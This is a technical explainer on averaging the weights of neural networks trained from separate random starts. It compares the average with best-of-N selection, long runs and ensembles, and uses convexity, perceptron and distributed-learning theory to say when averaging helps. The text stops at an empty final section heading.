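# Averaging neural network weights from several random starts: when it beats a single start, and when it fails

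## What is averaged, and what the average has to beat

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins from weights drawn at random (the random initialisation) and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Two runs of the same training program therefore end with different weights. Weight averaging turns several such end points into one network, in which every weight is the mean of the corresponding weights in the trained networks. For $N$ networks of the same architecture, with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, the weight average is

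$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i .$$

Weight averaging combines the networks from $N$ training runs into a single network that is no larger or slower than any of them. How well it performs depends on how the runs began. To judge whether it was worth making, we have to compare it with what else the same computing time could have produced.

The randomness in a training run comes from its seed, the number used to initialize a pseudorandom generator. One seed usually determines both the initial weights and the order of the training examples, though some experimenters vary the two separately. An *independent start* is a run with its own initial weights and its own data order. A *member* is a trained network that goes into an average. Researchers evaluate the averaged network on held-out data, which are examples not used in training.

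Weight averaging is closely related to interpolation and ensembling. An *interpolation* combines the weights of two networks as $\lambda\theta_a + (1-\lambda)\theta_b$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the plain average is the case $\lambda = 1/2$. An *ensemble* runs every network on each input and averages their predictions. Averaging weights gives the same result as averaging predictions for a purely linear model, but generally not for a network with hidden layers. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference.

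### Three operations with one name

"Averaging initialisations" can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

Averaging random weights before any training uses no data and is equivalent to drawing one set of weights at a smaller scale. If each initial weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean of $N$ independent draws is also normal with mean zero, but its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The average of a hundred initialisations therefore has the same distribution as a single initialisation with a tenth of the standard deviation. If the smaller scale helps training, one could set it directly.

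Averaging networks *after* they have trained from different initial weights is the hard case. Each network has learned something, but nothing in training makes a given weight play the same role in two networks. Networks also have a permutation symmetry, which means that reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A plain average may therefore blend unrelated units.

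The third operation averages runs that branch from one set of weights, typically copies of a pretrained network that are then trained further (fine-tuned) by different people or with different settings. This is much easier than averaging independently trained networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes weight averaging as known to work well for models fine-tuned from a shared foundation model, while merging independently trained ones remains challenging. Runs labeled "different seeds" may fall into either case, because two fine-tuning runs with different seeds still share nearly all their starting weights.

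### What a zero barrier promises

The usual measure of whether two networks can be averaged is the barrier. Walk in a straight line through weight space from one network to the other, and record how far the loss rises above what the two ends would lead one to expect:

$$B(\theta_a,\theta_b) = \max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\Big(\mathcal L\big(\lambda\theta_a+(1-\lambda)\theta_b\big) - \big[\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_a)+(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_b)\big]\Big).$$

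$\mathcal L$ is the loss, and the term in square brackets is the average of the two networks' losses, weighted the same way as their parameters. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have *linear mode connectivity*.

A zero barrier does not guarantee that the average beats the better of the two networks. If their losses are 0.50 and 0.60, it guarantees only that the halfway network has a loss of at most 0.55. That would be a striking result for two independent starts, but the average could still be worse than the network with a loss of 0.50. The barrier also does not measure any gain from averaging. The difference is exactly zero at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, so its maximum is never negative, and a halfway network with a loss of 0.40 could have the same barrier as one with a loss of 0.55. Some experimenters, including Ito and colleagues in their results, instead report the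 value at $\lambda = 1/2$, which can be negative.

A zero barrier means that the averaged network performs no worse than the mean performance of the two endpoints. It does not show that the average beats a typical member, let alone that averaging was the best use of the computing time, which is what anyone deciding whether to average needs to know.

### Four baselines and what they cost

Take one training run as the unit of cost. The alternatives to a weight average then look like this.

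| Option | Training | Work before use | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One independent start | 1 run | none | 1 network |
| Best of $N$ | $N$ runs | scoring $N$ networks on held-out data | 1 network |
| One long run | as much as $N$ runs, in sequence | none | 1 network |
| Ensemble | $N$ runs | none | $N$ networks in memory, $N$ passes per input |
| Weight average | $N$ runs | averaging, and often some repair | 1 network |

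The mean score of the single starts is the easiest baseline to beat, since the average has used $N$ times the training. It is still worth reporting, because an average that falls below it performs worse than its members do on average. Best of $N$ means training $N$ independent starts and keeping the one with the best held-out score. Anyone who can build a weight average can also do this, with almost no extra computation. The long run uses the same total computation to train a single network. Its drawback is that it takes longer to finish, because $N$ separate runs can proceed in parallel on $N$ machines, while one long run is harder to split.

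The ensemble is usually the most accurate of the four, but it takes the most computation to run. In *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) compared ensembles with the best single network on two image-recognition benchmarks. On CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks reached 84.3% accuracy, against 80.2% for the single network with the best held-out score. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks reached 78.7%, against 76.8% for the best one. A weight average takes only as much computation to run as one network, so it would be very attractive if it captured most of that gain of two to four points.

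The single-network figures in that comparison came from an attempt to build a greedy soup, a weight average that adds another network only if held-out accuracy does not fall. With independent starts, the procedure never added a second network, so the result was simply the best of $N$.

Neither best of $N$ nor the long run is consistently better. *Merging of neural networks* (Pašen and Boža, 2022) compared the best of three short runs with one long run, using the same total number of epochs (passes through the training data) for each. On a set of dog photographs with LeNet, a small early network design, best of three averaged 38.5% accuracy and the long run 37.8%. The long run did better with ResNet-18 on the same photographs, 81.3% to 80.6%, and with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, 67.5% to 67.0%. The LeNet difference is uncertain because results varied by 0.7 to 1.0 points across ten repetitions.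 The long run's two wins are larger relative to the noise, though each rests on only five repetitions. On ImageNet, training a single ResNet-18 for 150 epochs instead of 90 raised its accuracy from 69.8% to 70.3%, a modest gain but more than many proposed improvements deliver. Many comparisons omit a long-run baseline, but Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues included one with ten times the usual number of epochs.

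### The arithmetic of best of N

How much should one expect from keeping the best run? Suppose the scores of independent starts follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected best of $N$ is then $\mu + c_N\sigma$, with

$$c_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ the probability of a draw below $x$. The integrand reads off directly: any of the $N$ runs may be the winner, it lands at $x$, and the other $N-1$ all land below it.

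| $N$ | $c_N$ | Expected best, mean 80%, standard deviation 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.17% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 80.25% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80.35% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80.46% |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from five runs to ten adds about a tenth of a point in this example. A weight average can also look better than it is. If an average of five such networks scored 80.2%, it would score higher than the typical member but lower than the best one.

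All this assumes that selection is noiseless, so that the run with the highest held-out score really is the best network. It often isn't.

### How much separate starts really differ

The best-known measurement of seed-to-seed spread comes from Picard (2021). *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, from 10,000 different seeds at 30 seconds a run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. (The normal formula predicts a best of about 90.9% for 10,000 draws, reasonably close to the observed maximum.) In 500 longer runs, the mean rose to 90.70% and the standard deviation was still 0.20. On ImageNet, the standard deviation was only about 0.1 over 50 seeds for each of three networks, but those runs are weak evidence about independent starts because they all began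 from shared pretrained weights with a fresh final layer.

Because the spread persisted after convergence, Picard inferred that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested that idea directly, and it mostly failed. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each, split the test images into two halves, and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

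A network's test score reflects both its true accuracy on the whole population of such images and its luck with the particular images in the test set. Jordan derived an estimator that separates the two. Across the fully trained CIFAR-10 runs, the standard deviation was 0.149 points for test scores and about 0.033 points for true accuracy. For 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points.

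These numbers can go straight into the best-of-$N$ calculation. If both quality and luck are roughly normal, a run's expected true advantage is its apparent advantage times $\sigma_{\text{true}}^2/\sigma_{\text{score}}^2$, so the real gain from keeping the best of $N$ is

$$c_N\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{score}}} .$$

For the CIFAR-10 runs, the best of five would score 0.17 points above the mean on the images used to select it, but its true advantage would be less than 0.01 points. In the earlier example with a mean of 80%, if half of the variance were luck, the accuracy of the best of five would fall from 80.35% on the selection images to 80.17% on new images.

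For two-class problems, Jordan also gives a way to estimate the variance of test error between runs without repeated training. When true accuracy barely varies and the pooled runs are well calibrated (of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats), this variance is close to the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. An error rate of 6% on 10,000 examples gives a standard deviation of 0.17 points. A single measurement showing a gain no larger than this is weak evidence that averaging helps.

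Some training does produce better and worse networks, though. When training stopped after four epochs instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. Unstable fine-tuning also produces real differences. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times on a sentence-matching task, accuracy had an observed standard deviation of 2.24 points and a true one of 2.08, compared with 0.80 and 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Differences can also appear when the data shifts. The ImageNet networks that were nearly identical on ordinary photographs had a true standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects.

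In an older disagreement about how to treat seeds, Bethard (2022) argued in *We need to talk about random seeds* that people should optimise the seed as they would the learning rate or any other setting. That seems right for BERT-Large, but for a fully trained image classifier it amounts to fitting the test set, and best-of-$N$ is a weak baseline for a weight average. The mean single start and the long run are more important baselines there.

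### Separate starts in language models

Benchmark size also explains much of the spread in language models' scores. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models of 7 billion weights on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. At the end of training, the standard deviation of their scores was 0.12 points on HellaSwag (about 10,000 sentence-completion questions), 0.87 on ARC-Challenge (about 1,200 science questions) and 1.75, or about three problems, on HumanEval (164 programming problems).

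Few people can afford to measure noise by training ten large models. To find a cheaper estimate, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained ten models of a billion weights with different initialisations and ten with different data orders. They compared the spread of final scores with the variation between successive checkpoints of one run, and the two were strongly correlated across benchmarks ($R^2$ of 0.82 for initialisation and 0.86 for data order). Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, ARC-Challenge accuracy covered a range of 1.7 points. Anyone with saved checkpoints from a single run can therefore roughly estimate how large a gain from averaging must be to exceed the noise.

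More recent measurements are consistent with this. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of web-data cleaning, pretrained a 400-million-weight model from five seeds on each of two text collections. The mean benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and the worst seed on the better collection beat the best seed on the other. A difference of three standard deviations is easy to see with five runs on each side, but gains from averaging are rarely that large.

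Fine-tuning on small language tasks is about ten times noisier. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the variance of accuracy over five seeds was 12.8 on COPA and 12.2 on MultiRC, two standard language-understanding tests. The standard deviation was therefore about 3.5 points on each. No seed was consistently better across tasks, including the popular choice 42, which some practitioners believe is lucky.

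Models with similar scores can behave quite differently. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They found that accuracy was largely stable across seeds, but the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers in accuracy and had sudden spikes in the loss. Best of $N$ would normally exclude such runs, but a plain weight average includes them unless someone screens them out first.

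*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full next-word probability distributions of models from the same collection, using five seeds per size. It measured the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become less alike. Models from different seeds first became more similar, while they were learning little beyond word frequencies. They then diverged sharply as they began to use context, and later slowly converged again. The larger models converged faster. The smallest ended training about as different from each other as they had begun, even though all of them had improved throughout. The models disagreed most on rare words and on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

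Jordan saw the same thing in image classifiers, where errors on different pictures were almost statistically independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test picture correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. An ensemble of equally good runs that fail on different examples can outvote individual mistakes. It is much less clear whether averaging their *weights* can also take advantage of these differences.

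### Running a fair test

Each repetition of a weight-averaging test needs a new group of starts. Ten trained networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so the 45 pairwise averages provide far less evidence than 45 independent averages would. It is better to train several separate groups of $N$ networks and, within each group, compare the weight average with the best member and the ensemble.

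Comparing within groups removes only the luck that all the candidates share. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports paired differences for three seeds of a language model with 3 billion weights, trained with and without an extra early stage. On a grammar benchmark, the baseline varied by 1.6 points between seeds, and the paired difference still ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so the sign of a single-seed result would have depended on which seed was used.

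*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in small grid worlds, contains a usable formula for how many repetitions such a comparison needs. Let $V$ be the variance of the paired difference from one repetition to the next and $\delta$ the true gap one hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of repetitions is

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} \right\rceil \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}.$$

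If the difference between a weight average and the best of five has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between groups, detecting a true gap of 0.2 points takes 18 groups, or 90 training runs. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points takes 71 groups. The study also splits $V$ into a part due to the training seed and parts due to the evaluation. A bigger test set shrinks the evaluation parts, but only more training runs help with the seed part. Training a large model this many times is infeasible, so small gains for such models are best reported as undecided.

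The value of $\lambda$ and the members to average should be chosen on one held-out set, and the final scores measured on another. Suppose someone tries eleven values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and keeps the best. Because $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$ are the two original networks, the chosen value cannot score below the better network on the data used to choose it, even if every true mixture is useless. The same problem arises in a search over which members to include. For a fair comparison, best of $N$ should use the same held-out set for its own selection. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues set aside 2% of the training data for choosing members. Ito and colleagues, who rescale the confidence of their networks before measuring the loss, fitted the scaling factor on 20% of the test set and measured the loss on the remaining 80%.

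Any such correction should be applied to the members as well as the average, since otherwise it may account for part of the measured gain. The long run needs a learning-rate schedule stretched to its full length, because a short schedule with extra epochs added at the end is an unfairly weak baseline. The comparison should also use several fresh seeds. Bethard examined 85 language-processing papers and judged that more than half used seeds in a risky way, for instance by fixing a single seed for replicability. A fixed seed lets others reproduce the same number, but it doesn't show whether other seeds would have given a different one.

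## When theory predicts a gain from averaging

The simplest reason to expect a gain is convexity. A function is convex when a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, like a string stretched across a bowl. If the loss is convex over the whole region that the members span, meaning every weighted mixture of them, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathcal L(\bar\theta)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal L(\theta_i).$$

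When the loss is convex in the weights, the loss of the averaged weights is at most the average of the members' losses. For two members, this is the definition of convexity at the midpoint, and applying the definition repeatedly extends the result to more members. Interchangeable starts all have the same expected loss, so taking expectations of both sides shows that the average does at least as well in expectation as one random start: $\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\bar\theta)]\le\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\theta_1)]$.

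Like a zero barrier, a convex loss does not guarantee that the average will beat the best member. Take a model with a single weight and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, which is lowest at zero. Members at 0 and 2 have losses of 0 and 2, and their average, at 1, has a loss of 0.5. This is better than the mean loss of 1 but worse than the better member's loss of 0. If the members are at −1 and 1 instead, each has a loss of 0.5 and their average has a loss of 0. The loss function is equally convex in both cases, but the average beats both members only when they err in opposite directions.

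Jensen's inequality applies to a convex loss but not to accuracy, which jumps when a prediction switches between correct and incorrect. If a convex loss has a single minimum and every run reaches it, all the runs end with the same weights and averaging them changes nothing. Any gain has to come from differences that remain after training, such as noise from the last steps or differences in the data each run saw.

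### A worked example

Near a minimum $\theta^*$, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic: it exceeds its lowest value by $\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H(\theta-\theta^*)$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Write each member as $\theta_i=\theta^*+b+\varepsilon_i$. Here $b$ is the error that all starts have in common, and $\varepsilon_i$ is an individual error with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Suppose that the individual errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$, so that their cross-covariance is $\rho\Sigma$. The expected excess loss of one start is then

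$$\tfrac12 b^\top Hb+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The cross terms vanish because the individual errors have mean zero.

Averaging leaves $b$ untouched, since every member contains it. The mean of the individual errors has covariance

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\big[N\Sigma+N(N-1)\rho\Sigma\big]=\Sigma\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N},$$

so the expected excess loss falls to

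$$\tfrac12 b^\top Hb+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)\,\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

Suppose the shared part costs 0.10, the individual part costs 0.08, and the correlation is 0.25.

| Members | Shared part | Individual part | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.126 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.120 |

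Averaging four members gives three quarters of the possible gain. Adding more members can't bring the loss below 0.12, because averaging removes only part of the correlated errors and none of the shared error.

The shared part of the error comes from what every run has in common: the quirks of the training set, regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small), and stopping training too early. One long run can reduce the error from stopping early, but averaging can't. So weight averaging should compare best with a long run when the averaged runs are already well trained and still differ noticeably from one another.

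The example also shows that an average should beat the best member when the members are all about equally far from the minimum but in different directions, as can happen with many weights. Choosing the best member then gains little, while averaging gives a point closer to the minimum. For instance, if the individual errors are normal and spread evenly over 1,000 directions in weight space, the loss of a single start has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The best of four would still have an expected excess loss of about 0.17, compared with 0.135 for the average.

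Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, used this picture to explain why averaging successive checkpoints of one run helps. Under strong simplifying assumptions, training at a constant learning rate amounts to drawing samples from a normal distribution centred on a minimum. In many dimensions, nearly all the samples lie on a thin shell around the minimum, and their mean lies inside the shell, closer to the minimum. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate for 300 epochs, the individual checkpoints scored about 65%, but the average of those from epoch 140 onward scored 81.7%. Conventional training of the same architecture for 200 epochs, with a falling learning rate, gave 80.8%.

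Those checkpoints all circled one minimum, as the example assumes. Early checkpoints are still moving toward the minimum, so they share a large error. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026) gives this as the reason for averaging only the last part of a run.

### Why the average of nearby networks resembles an ensemble

Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy are convex in a network's predictions, though not in its weights. By Jensen's inequality, an ensemble that averages its members' predicted values or probabilities therefore has a loss no higher than the members' mean loss. The weight-averaged network should have most of this advantage if it makes nearly the same predictions as the ensemble.

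Izmailov and colleagues show by Taylor expansion when the two agree. Let $f(\theta)$ be the network's output for some input and $\Delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta$ the displacement of member $i$ from the average. Then

$$f(\theta_i)=f(\bar\theta)+\nabla f(\bar\theta)^\top\Delta_i+\tfrac12\Delta_i^\top\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\Delta_i+\dots$$

The displacements sum to zero by construction. Averaging this equation over the members therefore cancels the first-order term and leaves

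$$\frac1N\sum_i f(\theta_i)-f(\bar\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\Delta_i^\top\nabla^2 f(\bar\theta)\,\Delta_i .$$

Two members, by contrast, differ at first order, by $\nabla f(\bar\theta)^\top(\Delta_i-\Delta_j)$. Halving every member's distance from the average therefore halves the disagreement between members but cuts the gap between the ensemble and the weight average to a quarter.

They checked this on CIFAR-100 with networks collected over 20 epochs of a single run. Successive networks gave the same label to at most 87.33% of the test images, while the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95.26%. The distance between predicted class probabilities was 0.126 for successive networks and 0.079 for the weight average and the ensemble. These distances are weaker evidence than they appear, because any member lies closer to the ensemble than to another member. If the deviations are independent,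 the factor is about $\sqrt2$, so a typical member might have been only about 0.09 from the ensemble. The experiment also used checkpoints from one run, which stay much closer together than networks from separate starts.

### Bias, variance, covariance and locality

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined the ensemble approximation with the classical analysis of an ensemble's error. Their method, DiWA, averages fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained starting point, but the decomposition itself is more general. For squared error and $N$ members produced by the same random procedure, the expected error of the weight average is

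$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{bias}^2(x,y)+\frac1N\mathrm{var}(x)+\frac{N-1}{N}\mathrm{cov}(x)\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

*Bias* is the difference between the correct answer and the mean prediction over all possible runs. Averaging does not reduce it, because every run is expected to make this error. Ramé and colleagues link large bias to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Their example is ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour correlates with the label during training but the correlation reverses at test time. Weight averaging fails there because every run learns to rely on colour.

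*Variance* measures how far one run's prediction typically falls from that mean prediction. Averaging divides it by $N$. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows when test inputs look unlike the training inputs, because training constrains the predictions less there. They prove a version of this for very wide networks, using a simplified model and holding the initial weights fixed, so the proof doesn't cover the variation that separate random initialisations add.

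*Covariance* measures how far two runs err together. If all members make identical predictions, covariance equals variance and nothing is gained. Subtracting the formula from the expected error of a single run gives the gain,

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{var}(x)-\mathrm{cov}(x)\big],$$

apart from the last term. This is the same gain as in the quadratic example, where the covariance was $\rho$ times the variance.

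The last term, *locality*, covers whatever the ensemble approximation leaves out. In it, $\bar\Delta^2$ is the expected squared distance between the average and the member farthest from it. The term has no usable constant, so it can't be used to work out in advance how close the members must be to the average. Ramé and colleagues relax locality in practice, requiring only that the loss stay low on the straight lines between members.

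Reducing the covariance term tends to increase the locality term. Covariance falls when members make different mistakes, which usually requires training them more differently, and this tends to move them apart in weight space.

It would be tempting to conclude that members should simply be very close, but the gain shrinks with distance as fast as the approximation error does. For the loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ on one example, expanding around the average gives

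$$\frac1N\sum_i\mathcal L(\theta_i)-\mathcal L(\bar\theta)\approx\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\big(\nabla f^\top\Delta_i\big)^2+\big(f(\bar\theta)-y\big)\,\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i\Delta_i^\top\nabla^2 f\,\Delta_i .$$

The squared term measures what an ensemble gains from disagreement among its members, and it is never negative. The remaining term measures the effect of replacing the ensemble with the weight average, which can help or hurt. Both terms are proportional to the squared distance between the members, so bringing the members closer makes the approximation more accurate without changing the terms' relative size. Their relative size depends on how much the network's gradients $\nabla f$ change between the members. Averaging works best where those gradients are nearly constant but still large enough for the members' predictions to differ.

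A rival explanation is that averages do well because they land in wide, flat regions of the loss. Izmailov and colleagues found that their averages lay in flatter regions than ordinary solutions. Ramé and colleagues argue that flatness can't be the full explanation when the test data differ from the training data, because weight averaging beats a method that optimizes directly for flatness. Both explanations can account for gains on data like the training data, but flatness doesn't explain why diversity among the averaged networks should matter.

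### Separate starts that do average well

Logistic regression is a classifier with a convex loss. It has no hidden units, so a given weight has the same role in every run. In a paper mainly about training deep networks as a group, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues included a small test of logistic regression on the Optical Handwritten Digits data. They trained models from ten separate starts, averaged the weights, and repeated the procedure ten times. Mean accuracy was 92.76% for the individual models and 93.62% for the averaged models.

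This is the clearest case of separate starts gaining from a plain average. The runs used a constant learning rate and updated the weights after every example, so they probably ended by jittering around a common minimum, much as in the quadratic example. If so, lowering the learning rate toward the end of a single run might have removed some of the same noise. The test didn't compare the average with such a run or with the best of the ten models, so it shows only a gain over the typical model. The gain is also specific to independent training. Replacing all ten models with their average after every epoch produced a final average that scored only 90.37%.

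The perceptron, a single artificial neuron, allows an exact calculation. It assigns an input $x$ to one of two classes according to the sign of $w\cdot x$. In the standard setup, a "teacher" perceptron with unknown weights labels the training examples. The "student" weight vectors that classify every example correctly form a convex set called the version space. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ both put an example on the correct side, so does $w_1+w_2$. An average of solutions is therefore always a solution.

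All of these solutions have zero training error, but their error rates on new inputs differ. Let $\alpha$ be the number of training examples per weight. Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon (1997), in *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron*, give the error rates when both the number of weights and $\alpha$ are large. A solution drawn at random from the version space has an error of about $0.625/\alpha$. The maximum-margin solution, which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example, reaches $0.5005/\alpha$. The Bayes-optimal error, the lowest that any method can achieve on average from the same examples, is $0.442/\alpha$. They credit Watkin with showing that the centre of mass of the version space, which is the average of all the solutions, achieves this optimal error.

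The geometry explains the size of the gain. A student's error is the angle between its weight vector and the teacher's, divided by $\pi$. Scale all vectors to length one, and let $r$ be the overlap (the dot product) between a random solution and the teacher and $q$ the overlap between two random solutions. The average of $N$ solutions still has overlap $r$ with the teacher, but its squared length has shrunk to $(1+(N-1)q)/N$, the same factor as in the quadratic example. Dividing by the length gives the cosine of the new angle,

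$$\cos\phi_N=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\big(1+(N-1)q\big)/N}} ,$$

which approaches $r/\sqrt q$ as $N$ grows. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) gives the limiting form, with a Bayes error of $\tfrac1\pi\arccos(r/\sqrt q)$. It is always below the error of a single student, because $\sqrt q$ is less than one.

The teacher is statistically equivalent to a random point in the version space, so $q=r$ and averaging many solutions raises the cosine from $r$ to $\sqrt r$. For small angles this divides the error by $\sqrt2$, which matches the drop from $0.625/\alpha$ to $0.442/\alpha$. Averaging $N$ solutions multiplies the error of a single solution by $\sqrt{(N+1)/(2N)}$. Two solutions give about $0.54/\alpha$, four give $0.49/\alpha$, which is slightly better than the maximum-margin solution, and ten give $0.46/\alpha$. Picking the best of $N$ solutions would give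 almost no improvement, because in very high dimensions nearly all random solutions have the same error.

*Neural Networks* gives the same two constants, 0.62 and 0.44, but says that a simple perceptron can't implement the Bayes classifier. That classifier is a majority vote over all the solutions rather than an average of their weights. *Generalizing with perceptrons in case of structured phase- and pattern-spaces* explains why this distinction disappears in the limit. When the number of averaged solutions is large but much smaller than the number of weights, the vote and the single averaged perceptron agree on almost every input.

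Two details limit how far the result carries over. First, the calculation assumes solutions drawn uniformly from the version space, and ordinary training from random weights doesn't sample that way. Second, Buhot and colleagues found that the centre of mass lies close to the boundary of the version space, far from the maximum-margin solution, and that the teacher lies even closer to the boundary. Averaging therefore does well in this case without finding the point farthest from the boundary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that averages succeed simply by moving to the middle of a wide region.

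### When members see different data

Statisticians have studied a close relative of weight averaging, in which $N$ machines each fit a model to their own $n$ examples and then average the results once. Zhang, Duchi and Wainwright (2012), in *Communication-Efficient Algorithms for Statistical Optimization*, proved that for smooth convex problems the expected squared error of the averaged weights is of order

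$$\frac{1}{Nn}+\frac{1}{n^2}.$$

The $1/(Nn)$ part is variance, which falls as the number of machines grows. The $1/n^2$ part comes from bias, the tendency of small-sample fits to err in the same direction, and adding machines does not reduce it. When there are fewer machines than examples per machine, the average's error shrinks at the same rate as that of one model fitted to all $Nn$ examples.

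This result doesn't transfer directly to separate starts on one dataset. Averaging removes sampling errors when each machine has its own examples, because those errors are independent. If every start trains on the same examples, the sampling error is part of the shared error $b$, and averaging can reduce only the error from randomness in training. Even when each machine has its own examples, the theory shows at most that the average matches the rate of a model trained on all the data.

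Zhang and colleagues removed some of the bias by having each machine refit its model on a fraction $s$ of its own examples. If the bias is roughly $c/n$, the smaller fit has bias $c/(sn)$, so the combination $(\bar\theta_{\text{full}}-s\,\bar\theta_{\text{small}})/(1-s)$ cancels this term. The remaining bias contributes only $1/n^3$ to the error. The fix requires a smoother loss and knowing how the bias depends on sample size.

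The gain from averaging depends on how smooth the loss is. In one constructed example, the loss is convex but its second derivative jumps at the minimum. Each fit then has a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the squared error of the average stays at order $1/n$ no matter how many machines take part.

Averaging can also fail on a smooth loss if the loss curves too weakly. Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, built a one-dimensional convex problem in which averaging over any number of machines gives an error of the same order as using just one. This can happen when the minimum curvature is below $1/(9\sqrt n)$. The example matters in practice because the curvature often comes from a regularisation penalty, which people weaken as the data grow. The bias correction does not fix the problem. Jensen's inequality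 still ensures that the average is no worse than a typical member, but averaging gains little more than that here.

Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026), in *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, worked out exactly where the limit falls. If each machine's bias shrinks as $n^{-k}$, the squared error of the plain average is of order $1/(Nn)+1/n^{2k}$, so averaging keeps up with a pooled fit until the number of machines outgrows $n^{2k-1}$. They give three examples with a single weight:

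- Estimating the frequency of a yes-or-no event has no bias, and the average equals the pooled estimate for any number of machines.
- Fitting a straight line through the origin to data that follow a cubic curve gives a bias of about $-0.576/n$. The number of machines can grow only in proportion to $n$.
- Adding a fourth-power penalty to a squared loss gives, for skewed data, a bias that shrinks as $1/n^2$. The limit rises to about $n^3$ machines.

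They also tested image classifiers, training small networks with one hidden layer on features from a fixed pretrained network. A central server had 8,192 examples, and the other machines shared 32,768. When those 32,768 were split between two machines, the weighted average of all the models scored 85.59%. When they were split among 512 machines, with 64 examples each, the average scored 80.66%. That was three points below the server's own model, even though the other models were trained on four times as much data in total as the server's. The models were poor in similar ways, and mismatched hidden units are an unlikely cause because all the networks in each repetition began from the same initial weights.

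### The assumptions that deep networks break

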